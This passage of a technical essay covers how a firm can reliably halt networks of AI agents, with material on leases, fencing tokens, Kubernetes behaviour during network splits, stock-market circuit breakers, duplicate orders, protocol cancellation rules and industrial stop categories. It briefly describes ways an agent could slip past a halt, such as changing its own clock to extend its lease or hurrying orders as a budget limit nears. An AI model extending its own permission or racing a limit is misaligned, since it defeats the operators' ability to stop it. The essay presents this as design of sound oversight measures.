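4. To halt the workers, an operator tells the server to stop renewing leases. The server also sends a direct halt signal, so that workers still in contact stop sooner.
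5. A worker that receives neither the signal nor a renewal stops starting orders when its lease expires.
6. The server waits until the last lease has expired, with an allowance for clock error. The operator can then assume that no correctly working program will start another order, even if some never replied.

If the server crashes and loses its list of leases, it can wait for the longest term it ever grants before assuming they have all expired.

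A lease is already slightly old when it reaches its holder, and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the holder's term:

holder's term = server's term − message delay − allowance for clock error

With a 30-second lease, a delay of 0.05 seconds and an allowance of 1 second, a worker should stop after 28.95 seconds.

Suppose a fault cuts the second region off from the permission server just after all 20 workers have renewed, but leaves their route to the supplier open. If their programs omit the allowance and their clocks are 1 second behind, they continue for 31 seconds. At two evenly spaced orders a second, they can start at most about 62 more orders, worth €31,000. About 50 orders would be more typical, because renewals would normally be spread over each 10-second interval and workers would have an average of 25 seconds left on their leases. Without leases, the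 region could start 7,200 orders an hour.

Clock faults are dangerous when a worker's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, because the worker may still be acting after the lease has expired by the server's clock. The opposite faults only make the worker stop too early and lose some useful work. An agent that could change its own machine's clock could also extend its lease, so it is safer for the gateway to hold the lease and check the time.

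Leases also reduce traffic, because an agent can act several times before it has to ask again, but the gain is small for slow workers. In the model by Gray and Cheriton, a lease holder that renews only when necessary makes one request for every 1 + R × t actions, where R is its actions per second and t is its term in seconds. With a 29-second term, one of the example firm's workers would make one request for every 3.9 orders, and an agent acting ten times a second would make one for every 291 actions.

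In a test on a file system, a 10-second lease removed nine-tenths of the traffic needed to keep copies up to date, and longer leases removed little more. The test used a recording of file use from a single computer in the 1980s, so a firm can't rely on it to choose a lease length for its agents. It does support the general pattern that most of the saving comes from the first few seconds of a lease.

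Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with the Andrew file system, which notified computers of changes but let them use their copies indefinitely. A computer that lost contact could keep using an outdated file, and the designers limited how long only by having it check every ten minutes. An expiring access token also limits how long an agent can act without contact, though that limit is often minutes or hours.

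### Refusing an agent that returns with an old permission

A program can check its lease, find it valid, and still act after the lease expires. Kleppmann (2016) explains that a computer may pause a program at any moment, for example to free up memory, and that such pauses have occasionally lasted minutes. If the pause comes between the check and the action and outlasts the lease, the program resumes and acts anyway. The network can also delay a request after the program has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds, three times the length of the example firm's lease.

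Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises every time the permission server grants a new lease. Suppose worker 17 holds token 33 when its program pauses. Its lease expires, and a replacement receives token 34 and sends an order with it. The supplier's system records the 34. When worker 17 resumes and sends an order with token 33, the system rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

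This works only if the receiving service checks the numbers. In a halt, there may be no replacement to present a higher number, so the firm has to raise the lowest number that the service accepts, as with the version numbers on access tokens. If the supplier cannot do this, the firm's gateway can, provided that the agents have no other route to the service and the gateway has received the new minimum.

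Chubby, a Google service that lets programs reserve files, offers a similar check. As Whittaker summarises it, a program can present a numbered proof of its reservation, and the receiving server checks with Chubby that the proof is still valid. A cruder option is to wait a set time before giving the reservation to another program. The receiving server does not have to do anything in this case, but a message delayed longer than the wait would still get through.

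Kleppmann distinguishes between failures that waste a little effort and failures that corrupt data or cause serious harm. By that test, the example firm might accept a lease without numbers for ordinary €500 orders, since a late one would do little harm. It should require the numbers for actions such as deleting records or paying out large sums.

### What Kubernetes does with machines it cannot reach

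Many firms run their agents on Kubernetes, which automatically replaces programs that fail. Each machine it manages sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds by renewing an entry called a lease. But the machine keeps running its programs if the renewals fail. The central control system uses the lease only to check whether the machine is in contact.

If heartbeats stop, the control system marks the machine as unreachable. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* gives the default wait as 40 seconds, while Kubernetes' documentation for version 1.34 gives 50. After another five minutes, the control system normally marks the machine's programs for removal. It cannot deliver that instruction, however, so the programs "may continue to run on the partitioned node", as Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* warns. (A node is one of the machines.)

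What happens next depends on how many machines have lost contact. The table shows how AWS says its Kubernetes service behaves with default settings, for groups of more than three machines. A zone is a set of machines that share a location label.

| Machines out of contact | Programs on those machines | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 55% of a zone | Keep running, but appear as "Terminating" | Start on other machines after about 5 minutes 40 seconds |
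| 55% or more of a zone, but not all | Keep running | None |
| A whole zone, when other zones still work | Keep running, but appear as "Terminating" | Start in the other zones |
| Every machine | Keep running | None |

AWS notes that results may differ with other set-ups. If a machine restarts while out of contact, its programs stay off until contact returns, because it has to get the list of programs to run from the control system.

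Suppose the example firm runs all 40 workers in one zone, and the machines running ten of them lose contact with Kubernetes but can still reach the queue and the supplier. About 5 minutes 40 seconds later, Kubernetes starts ten replacements. The firm now has 50 workers placing five orders a second, and its screen shows the original ten as terminating. If the workers' own programs had enforced a 30-second lease, those ten would have stopped about five minutes before the replacements started.

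If an operator forces the deletion, the screen will look correct, but the agent may still be running with no record of it. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, which covers programs that each need a unique identity, explains that a forced deletion removes a program's record without waiting for confirmation that the program has stopped. A replacement can then start under the same name, possibly while the original is still running.

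Kubernetes' developers later added a faster way to replace programs on a failed machine. The design document, *KEP-2268* (2019), requires a person to confirm that the machine is shut down or beyond recovery. It excludes machines that have only lost contact, because the developers had no way to determine whether it was safe to detach the storage the programs were using. When halting agents, a firm should likewise confirm through the power supply or the cloud provider that an unreachable machine is off, or cut its routes to everything it could affect.

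### When only the control system has failed

A system that fails closed stops acting when it loses contact with its control system, and one that fails open keeps acting. Kubernetes' machines fail open. This suits a website, because customers can keep using it while engineers repair the connection. An agent under a lease fails closed, so it also stops when it is working properly and only the permission server is down.

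Facebook's outage included a false stop of this kind. Its DNS servers were built to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, since that normally meant a bad connection at their own site. When the backbone failed, the servers at every site lost contact and withdrew. They were still working, but nobody outside could find them.

Kubernetes cancels some mass removals when most machines in a zone appear to be lost. This exception would be unsafe in a halt system, because if workers ignored an expired lease whenever most of the others had also lost contact, a widespread network fault would leave the whole group running with no way to stop it.

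The choice depends on how likely it is that the firm needs a halt while contact is lost, and on the cost of each mistake. If p is that likelihood, stopping is better when:

p × harm from an unwanted action > (1 − p) × cost of delaying a wanted one

Suppose an unwanted order costs the firm €500 and delaying a wanted order costs €5. Stopping is then better if p is more than about 1 percent. If the firm could return the goods for €50, the threshold would rise to about 9 percent. For an agent that can delete a customer database, even a tiny p would justify stopping. An agent that watches for gas leaks might do more harm by stopping, so it should carry on and alert a person.

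The firm should not estimate p from ordinary network faults alone. A faulty agent may itself cause the loss of contact by overloading the network, and an attacker may deliberately cut the control link. If agents fail open, cutting that link is enough to prevent a halt.

The length of the lease determines how many brief faults cause false stops. The next table assumes that each worker renews its lease after a third of it has passed and that clocks may be off by 1 second.

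| Lease | Most orders a cut-off region can start | Longest fault that stops no worker | Renewals a day, all 40 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 22 | About 7 seconds | 1,036,800 |
| 30 seconds | 62 | 20 seconds | 345,600 |
| 5 minutes | 602 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 34,560 |
| 15 minutes | 1,802 | 10 minutes | 11,520 |

Extra permission servers can prevent some false stops, but if each region had an independent server, the one in a cut-off region would go on renewing leases after staff had ordered a halt. The firm could instead place three servers in different locations and require two to agree on each renewal. One server could then fail without stopping any agents, and agents in a region cut off with a single server would lose their permission. Where mistakes would be serious, Kleppmann recommends using an established system for this kind of agreement.

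The firm can also set a separate rule for each type of action. When contact is lost, its gateways could refuse new orders but let workers keep checking prices and reading stock records. Purchasing would still stop during a false alarm, but the workers would have current information when it resumed.

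## Halts in one market while linked markets kept trading

A halt can stop one part of a network as planned and still cause trouble elsewhere, because programs still running may depend on the part that stopped. Financial markets have the best records of this. American exchanges have paused trading in one kind of investment several times while closely related ones kept trading. Unlike a firm's kill function, these pauses apply to every trader in the paused market.

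### How trading programs link separate markets

An investor who expects large American companies to do well can buy their shares, an exchange-traded fund, or a future. An exchange-traded fund holds many companies' shares and itself trades like a share. A future here is a contract whose value follows an index of share prices. The E-mini, a heavily traded future, follows the S&P 500 index of large companies and trades on CME Group's exchange.

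Trading programs keep the prices of all three close together. If a fund costs $98 while the shares it holds are worth $100, a program can buy the fund and sell the shares. This raises the price of the fund and lowers the price of the shares until the gap is too small to trade profitably. This practice, called arbitrage, also spreads price drops between markets. When futures drop, programs buy the cheap futures and sell the shares, which lowers share prices too.

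If an exchange halts some of the shares, a program can no longer sell them or see what they are worth. It can only estimate the least that the fund's holdings might be worth:

lowest likely value = last known value × (1 − halted fraction × possible fall)

Suppose half of a fund's holdings have halted, and a trading program allows for those holdings having fallen 10 percent since they last traded. If all the fund's holdings were last worth $100 together, they might now be worth only $95, so the program will pay no more than that for the fund. The fund's price can therefore fall 5 percent before such programs start buying.

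### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. SEC chair Schapiro (2010) testified that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 3.9 percent at 2:42 p.m. and fell roughly another 5.5 percent in the next five minutes.

Futures fell first and shares followed, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). CME Group later testified that at about 2:45:28, several traders sold 1,100 E-mini contracts and the price dropped 12.75 points in half a second. The gap between the best buy and sell offers widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5.

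The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group had designed this pause to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the highest offer to buy was 1,056.50, just above the low of 1,056, and the price rose by more than 40 points.

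Some shares were still falling. The table gives CME Group's times, converted to Eastern time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:45:28 | E-mini futures reach their low and pause for five seconds |
| 2:45:47 | 3M reaches its low of $67.98 |
| 2:45:52 | The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slows trading in Procter & Gamble |
| 2:46:10 | The NYSE slows trading in Accenture |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its low of $39.37 |
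| 2:47:54 | Accenture reaches its low of one cent |
| 2:50:36 | The NYSE slows trading in 3M |

The NYSE acted under its own rule for sharp price moves, which did not bind other exchanges. Orders moved to those exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares kept falling for 83 seconds after the NYSE slowed trading in them, and Accenture's for 104 seconds. Accenture could trade at one cent because traders had left stub quotes, which are token offers at prices they never expected to trade at. The SEC later banned stub quotes.

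CME Group suggested that differences between the exchanges' rules might explain the crash in shares, though it called the evidence inconclusive. CME had an interest in this explanation, since the fall had begun in its own market. 3M's shares do not fit it, because their price reached its low nearly five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in them.

About 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, according to a preliminary report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The figure appears in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a later review of market-wide halts.

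One event cannot show whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. The futures turned upwards at the time of the pause, and so did the largest fund that follows the S&P 500, as one would expect if arbitrage links them. But a pause that starts during the steepest part of a fall will often coincide with the lowest price, even if it has no effect.

No market-wide halt took place. The Dow fell about 9 percent, just short of the 10 percent trigger, and a slightly larger fall would not have caused a halt either, because the rules did not allow a first-level halt after 2:30 p.m.

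### Price bands and a common market-wide halt

After the flash crash, the SEC approved automatic halts for single shares and later replaced them with price bands. A band limits how far a share's price can move from its average over the previous five minutes. With a 5 percent band and an average of $50, the share can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every American exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. Orders can no longer move to an exchange that is still trading the share, the way orders for Procter & Gamble did.

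The exchanges also revised their market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers. They had introduced these in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6 percent in one day in October 1987. Choosing the triggers has taken trial and error.

| Triggers from | Fall in the index | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points, then about 12% and 19% | The market never reached them |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | On 27 October 1997, a fall of 4.5% halted trading and a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day |
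| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | The 2010 crash did not reach them |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | The market reached the first level four times in March 2020 |

The 1997 triggers were fixed numbers of points, so smaller percentage falls set them off as the index rose. By October, they halted trading after a percentage fall that the market had already reached on 11 days since 1945. A firm that sets its agents' limits as fixed amounts can have the same problem as its business grows.

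Since 2012 the trigger has been a fall in the S&P 500, which covers more companies than the Dow and makes halts easier to coordinate with futures markets. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

### 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015

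Price bands faced a severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after falls abroad. In the first 15 minutes, more than 20 percent of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10 percent below their previous close, according to an SEC staff research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

The bands caused 1,278 halts that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the SEC staff found that 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds, and 220 were in other securities. Those 327 products halted just over three times each on average, while 80 percent of all exchange-traded products never halted.

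Safeguards against sharp falls kept nearly half of the shares the funds held from trading at the NYSE opening. Without current prices, programs could not value the funds reliably or offset the risk of buying them. Many market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, stopped arbitrage between the funds and the shares they held, according to a commentary on Hedge Fund Alpha. The SEC's chair told a committee that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Falling funds then hit their own price bands and halted too, so traders could no longer use them to offset the risk of holding shares.

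Missing share prices cannot be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews notes that a fund following the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of firms willing to take the other side. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to halt. The shortage could have resulted partly from the missing prices, but also from fear of a further fall.

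The bands had worked as designed in each security. Their designers had mainly planned for a typing error or sudden news about one company, and had not necessarily expected hundreds of pauses at once. The exchanges also lacked a uniform approach, a problem the SEC staff examined, according to National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016).

### How the market-wide halts worked in March 2020

In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days, triggering a market-wide trading halt each time. The exchanges and FINRA wrote the 2021 review of these halts at the SEC's request, with advisers from six investment and trading firms. The review gives detailed figures, but the organizations involved ran or used the system they were judging.

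| Date in 2020 | Halt | Reopening begins | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 9:49:13 | –8.0% | –7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9:50:44 | –9.6% | –9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 9:45:01 | –12.2% | –12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 1:11:17 | –9.8% | –5.2% |

A central data service receives a new value for the index every second. When the index has fallen 7 percent, the service sends a warning to the exchanges and other subscribers. The exchange on which each share is listed then sends a halt message for that share, and another message when the share can reopen. Other exchanges wait to resume trading the share until the listing exchange has reopened it and new price bands are available.

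On each of the four days, the NYSE also opened a conference call before the index reached the trigger and alerted a list of staff at exchanges, regulators and clearing houses (the organisations that settle trades). The call stayed open until everything was trading again.

All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds halted promptly, according to the MWCB Working Group. Options exchanges halted about 900,000 contracts but had to cancel roughly 5,000 trades reported after the halts began. CME Group did not subscribe to the data service, so its staff stopped futures by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. This took about a minute each time, and the roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime were not cancelled.

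The linked markets also had different limits. Overnight, futures could fall no more than 5 percent, and they reached that limit before the first three halts, so traders could not tell from the futures price whether shares were about to open 5 percent lower or with the 7 percent drop that would halt trading. In October 2020 CME Group widened the overnight limit to 7 percent. It also began reopening futures five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, to give share traders a current price. The trading firm Optiver still sees a gap and proposes, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, extending coordinated halts to the hours before shares open.

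The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, often the most volatile part of the day, so prices might have steadied anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after reopening, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market overall. It also found that exchanges reopened at noticeably different times.

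### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A trader who expects a trading halt soon may sell at once for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough traders do this, their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) traces it to a theoretical model by Subrahmanyam, in which prices move more violently as they approach the trigger.

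The best-known example is from China, where new market-wide rules in January 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent move. The market reached both triggers on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rules. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* also reports a magnet effect in individual Chinese shares. On crash days, offers to buy disappeared near the lower price limit while offers to sell soared. The theory predicts this pattern, but ordinary panic could also produce it.

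The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the trigger, but said it was hard to know what would have happened without a circuit breaker. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* (2022), a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that traders held back before the halts. The federation represents exchanges, so it has a stake in the finding.

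The MWCB Working Group found no evidence that the 7 or 13 percent triggers attracted prices, which is known as a magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell by 6.07 percent and then recovered without reaching 7 percent. After each of the four halts it fell further but never reached 13 percent. This is evidence against a strong magnet effect at 13 percent, but the evidence about 7 percent is weaker because the effect would occur in the minutes before a halt, and on 16 March the halt came one second after the opening.

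The Chinese and American experiences may be compatible because the two countries' triggers differed. China's second trigger was only two percentage points below the first and closed the market for the day, so a trader who waited risked being locked in overnight. The second American trigger is six points below the first and pauses trading for 15 minutes. SEC staff had raised a similar concern about 27 October 1997, when the second American trigger was also close to the first and closed the market. Today's 20 percent trigger also closes the market for the day, but the market has never reached it, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

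How well a halt works also depends on why prices are falling. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in a computer simulation that price limits and halts prevented falls about equally well when they had the same settings. But the simulation covered mistaken orders in a single share, which people can correct during a pause. Investors who are selling because of a pandemic still have that reason to sell when the pause ends.

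### What agents at different firms lack

American exchanges could halt trading together in March 2020 because they had a shared trigger, a list of participants and a duty to obey the halt. The next table compares the exchanges with the example firm and its suppliers.

| A joint halt needs | American exchanges in 2020 | The example firm and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared trigger | A fall in the S&P 500, measured every second | No common measure of trouble |
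| A list of participants | Every exchange, with named contacts | The firm's own suppliers, but not their subcontractors |
| A duty to obey | Common rules approved by the SEC | Only what their contracts require |

Without these, a stop at one firm can just move the problem to another. Suppose the supplier's agent notices the unwanted orders and refuses them, but the firm has programmed its workers to try a second supplier after a refusal. The workers will then place the same orders there, much as orders for Procter & Gamble moved from the NYSE to other exchanges. The first supplier's agent should therefore reply that it has halted the orders as suspicious, not just that it cannot fill them. The firm should program its workers to treat that reply as a reason to stop buying the product from any supplier.

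Agents that use a halted agent's information also need to know about the halt. If the firm sets its own prices from the supplier's quotes, its pricing agent might go on using the last quote for hours. The pricing agent should mark that quote as out of date and either keep its prices unchanged or ask a person, because the supplier's price may have changed without a new quote arriving.

Agents might also rush to act as a limit approaches. If the orchestrator can see that little of the €60,000 budget remains, and it has been told to secure enough stock, it might bring orders forward. The market evidence does not show whether AI agents would do this, but the firm can lower the risk with little effort by tracking the remaining budget in the gateway, where agents cannot see it.

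The shared trigger is the hardest part to copy. Anyone can watch a share index fall, but an unwanted €500 order looks like any other order. A group of firms would probably have to let any member declare an incident, and each member would then have to stop for the others' false alarms. If ten firms each raised one false alarm a year, every firm would stop ten times a year instead of once. They could limit the disruption by specifying the product or type of agent concerned in each alarm, so that the others stop only the trades that could spread the fault.

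## Stopping safely when work is already under way

Even when a halt reaches every agent, the firm still has to deal with the work those agents have begun. In the example network, about 20 orders are in progress at any moment and another 300 tasks are waiting in the queue. If the firm simply ends all 41 programs, some of this work is lost, some continues elsewhere, and some comes back when the programs restart.

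### What a halt finds in progress

| Kind of work | In the example network | What happens if the firm only ends its agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running calls | 4 orders at the model and 4 in the workers' programs | The orders never leave, and nobody records how far they got |
| Queued tasks | 300 tasks | They wait for the next worker |
| Scheduled jobs | Worker 17's price check at 14:00 | The scheduler starts the check on time |
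| Half-finished transactions | Orders that the supplier has confirmed but no worker has entered in the stock records | The records stay wrong |
| Requests that another firm has received | 12 orders at the supplier | The supplier completes them |

A transaction is a group of steps that leaves a system's records correct only if every step is completed. Suppose each worker enters its order in the stock records once the supplier confirms it. If the firm shuts down the workers while 12 orders are awaiting confirmation, the goods will arrive but the records will still show a shortage. When the orchestrator restarts, it will read the shortage and order the goods again. Halting the workers because of a false alarm could therefore create 12 duplicate orders.

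### How a stopped task comes back

Many task queues do not delete a task when a worker takes it. They hide it from other workers and make it available again if the first worker does not confirm completion within a time limit. This protects work against crashes, but the queue cannot distinguish a halted worker from a crashed one. Suppose the limit is 30 seconds and the firm ends all 40 workers at once. No worker is left to confirm the 20 orders in progress, so those tasks become available again within 30 seconds. The queue then holds 320 tasks, 12 of which have already produced orders at the supplier.

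After a halt, a supervisor, a program that restarts others when they fail, can put the stopped tasks back to work. If it restarts the workers after 5 seconds, they place all 320 orders, worth €160,000, in about 80 seconds. Similarly, a power tool left switched on can start by itself when the electricity returns, so some motors have a breaker that keeps the power off until a person resets it. In an agent network, the block on new starts has to cover the supervisor too, and stay in place until a person lifts it.

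Retries can also duplicate orders. A program that gets no reply to a request often sends it again. If the halt cuts the connection after the supplier has accepted an order but before its reply arrives, the worker's program has no confirmation that the order went through and may resend it when the connection returns. If the program tries each request up to three times and the queue offers each task up to three times, the attempts multiply, and one task can produce nine orders.

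Temporal is a workflow engine, software that tracks a job's steps and repeats those that fail. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* explains that when a step exceeds its time limit, the engine can schedule another attempt but does not stop the first, so both may run at once. If the first attempt finishes late, the engine discards its result. If both attempts had placed an order with a supplier, the engine's record would show only one. By default, a task can wait in Temporal's queue indefinitely, so it could run days after a halt if staff had not removed it.

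### Giving each request a number

A unique number lets the receiver recognise a repeated request:

1. The orchestrator gives each task a number before any worker attempts it, and the queue stores the number with the task.
2. Every attempt to place the order carries that number.
3. The supplier saves the number and the order in a single step.
4. If the same number arrives again, the supplier returns its earlier reply and creates no new order.

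The number has to stay the same for every attempt at a task, because a new number would make a retry look like a new order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) numbers agents' requests to their tools, but its *Key Changes* (2026) requires a program whose web connection breaks to resend its request under a new number. The firm therefore has to put its own number inside the order. For messages between agents, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows the receiver to detect duplicates by their message number but does not require it, so the firm has to ask each supplier whether its agent does this.

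An AI agent may write an order differently when it retries, for example by requesting 500 units on the first attempt and 480 on the second. Clix's *API Reference* describes an A2A service that treats a repeated number with different contents as a conflict. The firm's gateway can avoid such conflicts by saving the first version of each order and resending it unchanged.

The supplier must also keep the numbers for longer than a halt might last. If it deletes them after 24 hours and the firm reopens its queue after a weekend, the 12 duplicate orders will go through. The numbers also don't block unwanted orders that are new to the supplier. The 300 waiting tasks carry numbers it has never seen, so staff must delete those tasks or give the gateway a list of cancelled numbers to refuse.

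### What a cancellation request promises

The current MCP and A2A specifications give the receiver of a cancellation request considerable freedom. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) allows a tool's server to ignore a cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished the work or cannot cancel it. Otherwise the server "should" stop, which in such specifications is a strong recommendation but not a requirement.

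When an agent reaches its tools over the web, closing the connection counts as cancelling, so ending the agent's program also signals its tools to stop. But under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server is only expected to stop "as soon as practical", and it must not send anything more about the request. An agent that cancels a payment may therefore never learn whether the money left, so the firm needs a separate way to look up the payment. Stopping also depends on how the tool is written. The Model Context Protocol toolkit for the Ruby programming language does not forcibly end a tool's code, so the author of a long-running tool has to make it check for cancellation.

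The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles some long jobs as tasks, which continue after the server has answered the original call. MCP's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work, and a task may still end as "completed". The program that requested the cancellation may delete its own record of the task immediately. This is risky in a halt because the July 2026 revision removed the standard command for listing a server's tasks, so a program that has deleted a task's identifier may have no way to find the task again. The firm should save every identifier and keep checking until each task reaches a final status.

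The A2A Protocol lets a client list its tasks, which makes leftover work easier to find. An agent that receives a cancellation request will try to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed", according to the specification, and the agent may reply that the task cannot be cancelled. Repeating the request does no harm, but a reply of "task not found" may mean that the agent has already cancelled and deleted the task, that the identifier was wrong, or that the client has no access.

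In Temporal, a running step receives a cancellation from the engine only when it sends a heartbeat, although some versions of Temporal's software also cancel a step locally when it runs out of time. To reduce traffic, the software sends heartbeats at most once every 30 seconds by default. If a developer sets a maximum gap between heartbeats, the interval becomes 80 percent of that gap, up to 60 seconds.

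With the default settings, one of the example firm's 5-second orders would normally finish before its next heartbeat, so a cancellation would arrive too late. For longer tasks, setting a maximum gap of 10 seconds between heartbeats would deliver the cancellation within about 8 seconds if the code sends heartbeats often enough, though the code may still ignore it. Temporal's *Activity Execution* says that a step receives only one cancellation request, so sending another does not help. AWS's *Cancelling activity tasks in Amazon SWF* says that Amazon's workflow service does not forcibly interrupt running tasks either.

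Protocols also differ on whether cancelling a task must cancel its sub-tasks. An earlier draft of the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, required the receiver of a cancellation request to cancel all nested work. The current version permits this but does not require it. *Cancel task*, a manual page from the defence company Anduril, leaves the decision to the agent carrying out the task, which must give a reason if it refuses.

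As with a share order, the firm should count the work as open until it has a final answer.

### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

The firm can also cut an agent off without asking, but that can cause damage. A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order because, as Perez explains, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas.

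*Management of Change*, a bulletin from the US Chemical Safety Board, describes a power failure that interrupted work while a drum was partly full of tarry oil. Electricity returned after 2 hours, but the plant needed another 10 hours to restore its steam supply. By then oil in the pipes had begun to solidify, so operators could not make the drum safe in the usual way, by injecting steam through the normal route.

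Equipment can stay dangerous long after it stops. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* describes a 2001 accident at a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia. Three workers died when they tried to open a vessel of hot plastic that was still under pressure 12 hours after a failed start-up.

About half of process-safety incidents in refining happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, according to a 2010 study cited in Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018). That figure includes start-ups and planned shutdowns as well as emergency ones, so it does not measure the danger of an abrupt stop. PMG's *How safe are emergency shutdowns in real life?* argues that designers often assume an emergency shutdown is always the safe response, although both the shutdown and the restart can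 endanger the plant.

Halting software partway through a task can leave it in a state that is safe only briefly. For example, an agent moving customer records between databases may have locked the old database and filled only half of the new one. Stopping the agent at that point leaves customers without a usable database.

Plant engineers therefore define a safe state in advance, a condition in which the stopped plant does no further harm. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to bring them to a halt in a safe state, but Perez notes that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to settle what counts as one. For the example firm, a safe state could mean that:

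- no order can leave the gateway;
- staff know which tasks are finished, cancelled or still uncertain;
- the stock records agree with the supplier's;
- the logs and the agents' notes are saved for inspection.

Switching everything off is not always enough. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and they take several days to regain capacity. To make the situation safe, someone else would have to take over the power controls.

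### Three categories of stop

Washington's transit authority gave its escalators two kinds of stop. A "glide stop", used for ordinary halts, brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency stop took effect immediately and could make riders fall. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robots. The table adds an equivalent for agents.

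| Category | On a machine | For an agent | Weakness for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End the program and cut its access at once | Leaves work half finished |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Refuse new tasks, finish or cancel current ones, then cut access and end the program | The agent can still act until the cut |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause the agent and keep its memory and credentials | The agent could start acting again |

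Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* bases the choice of stop category on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. In a dangerous situation, however, a machine may use only category 0 or 1, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. The same restriction makes sense for agents, because a paused agent that keeps its credentials can act again if its program has a fault or someone resumes it by mistake. Category 2 suits routine maintenance, or a brief check of an agent that nobody suspects of doing harm.

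A Category 1 stop depends on the final power cut for safety. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the controlled part of the stop as "not safety-relevant". An agent that is winding down is still running the software that may be at fault, so a timer outside the agent should cut its access at a fixed deadline, even if the agent reports that it needs longer.

Machines can also coast after the power is cut, and Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the area until the machines stop. The 12 orders at the supplier are the example firm's equivalent. Even a category 0 stop does not affect them, and staff should not correct the stock records until they know what happened to each order.

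### Choosing between an immediate and an orderly stop

An orderly stop is better when:

extra harm per second × extra seconds < cost of the broken work it avoids

In the example network, an orderly stop would let through the 8 orders that have not yet reached the supplier, at four a second for 2 seconds. If each unwanted order costs the firm its full €500, the extra harm is €4,000. An immediate stop prevents this but leaves 20 orders whose outcome no worker has recorded. If checking each one takes €30 of staff time, the checks cost €600, so the firm should stop at once. If it could return unwanted goods for €50 an order, the extra harm from an orderly stop would be only €400, and an orderly stop would be slightly better.

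The balance could be very different for the agent moving customer records. Suppose it needs another 60 seconds to finish, and interrupting it would cost €50,000 in repairs. Letting it finish is better if it does less than about €830 of harm a second. Staff should therefore wait if the agent is only slowing down a website at a cost of €100 a second, but cut it off if it is deleting records worth €5,000 a second.

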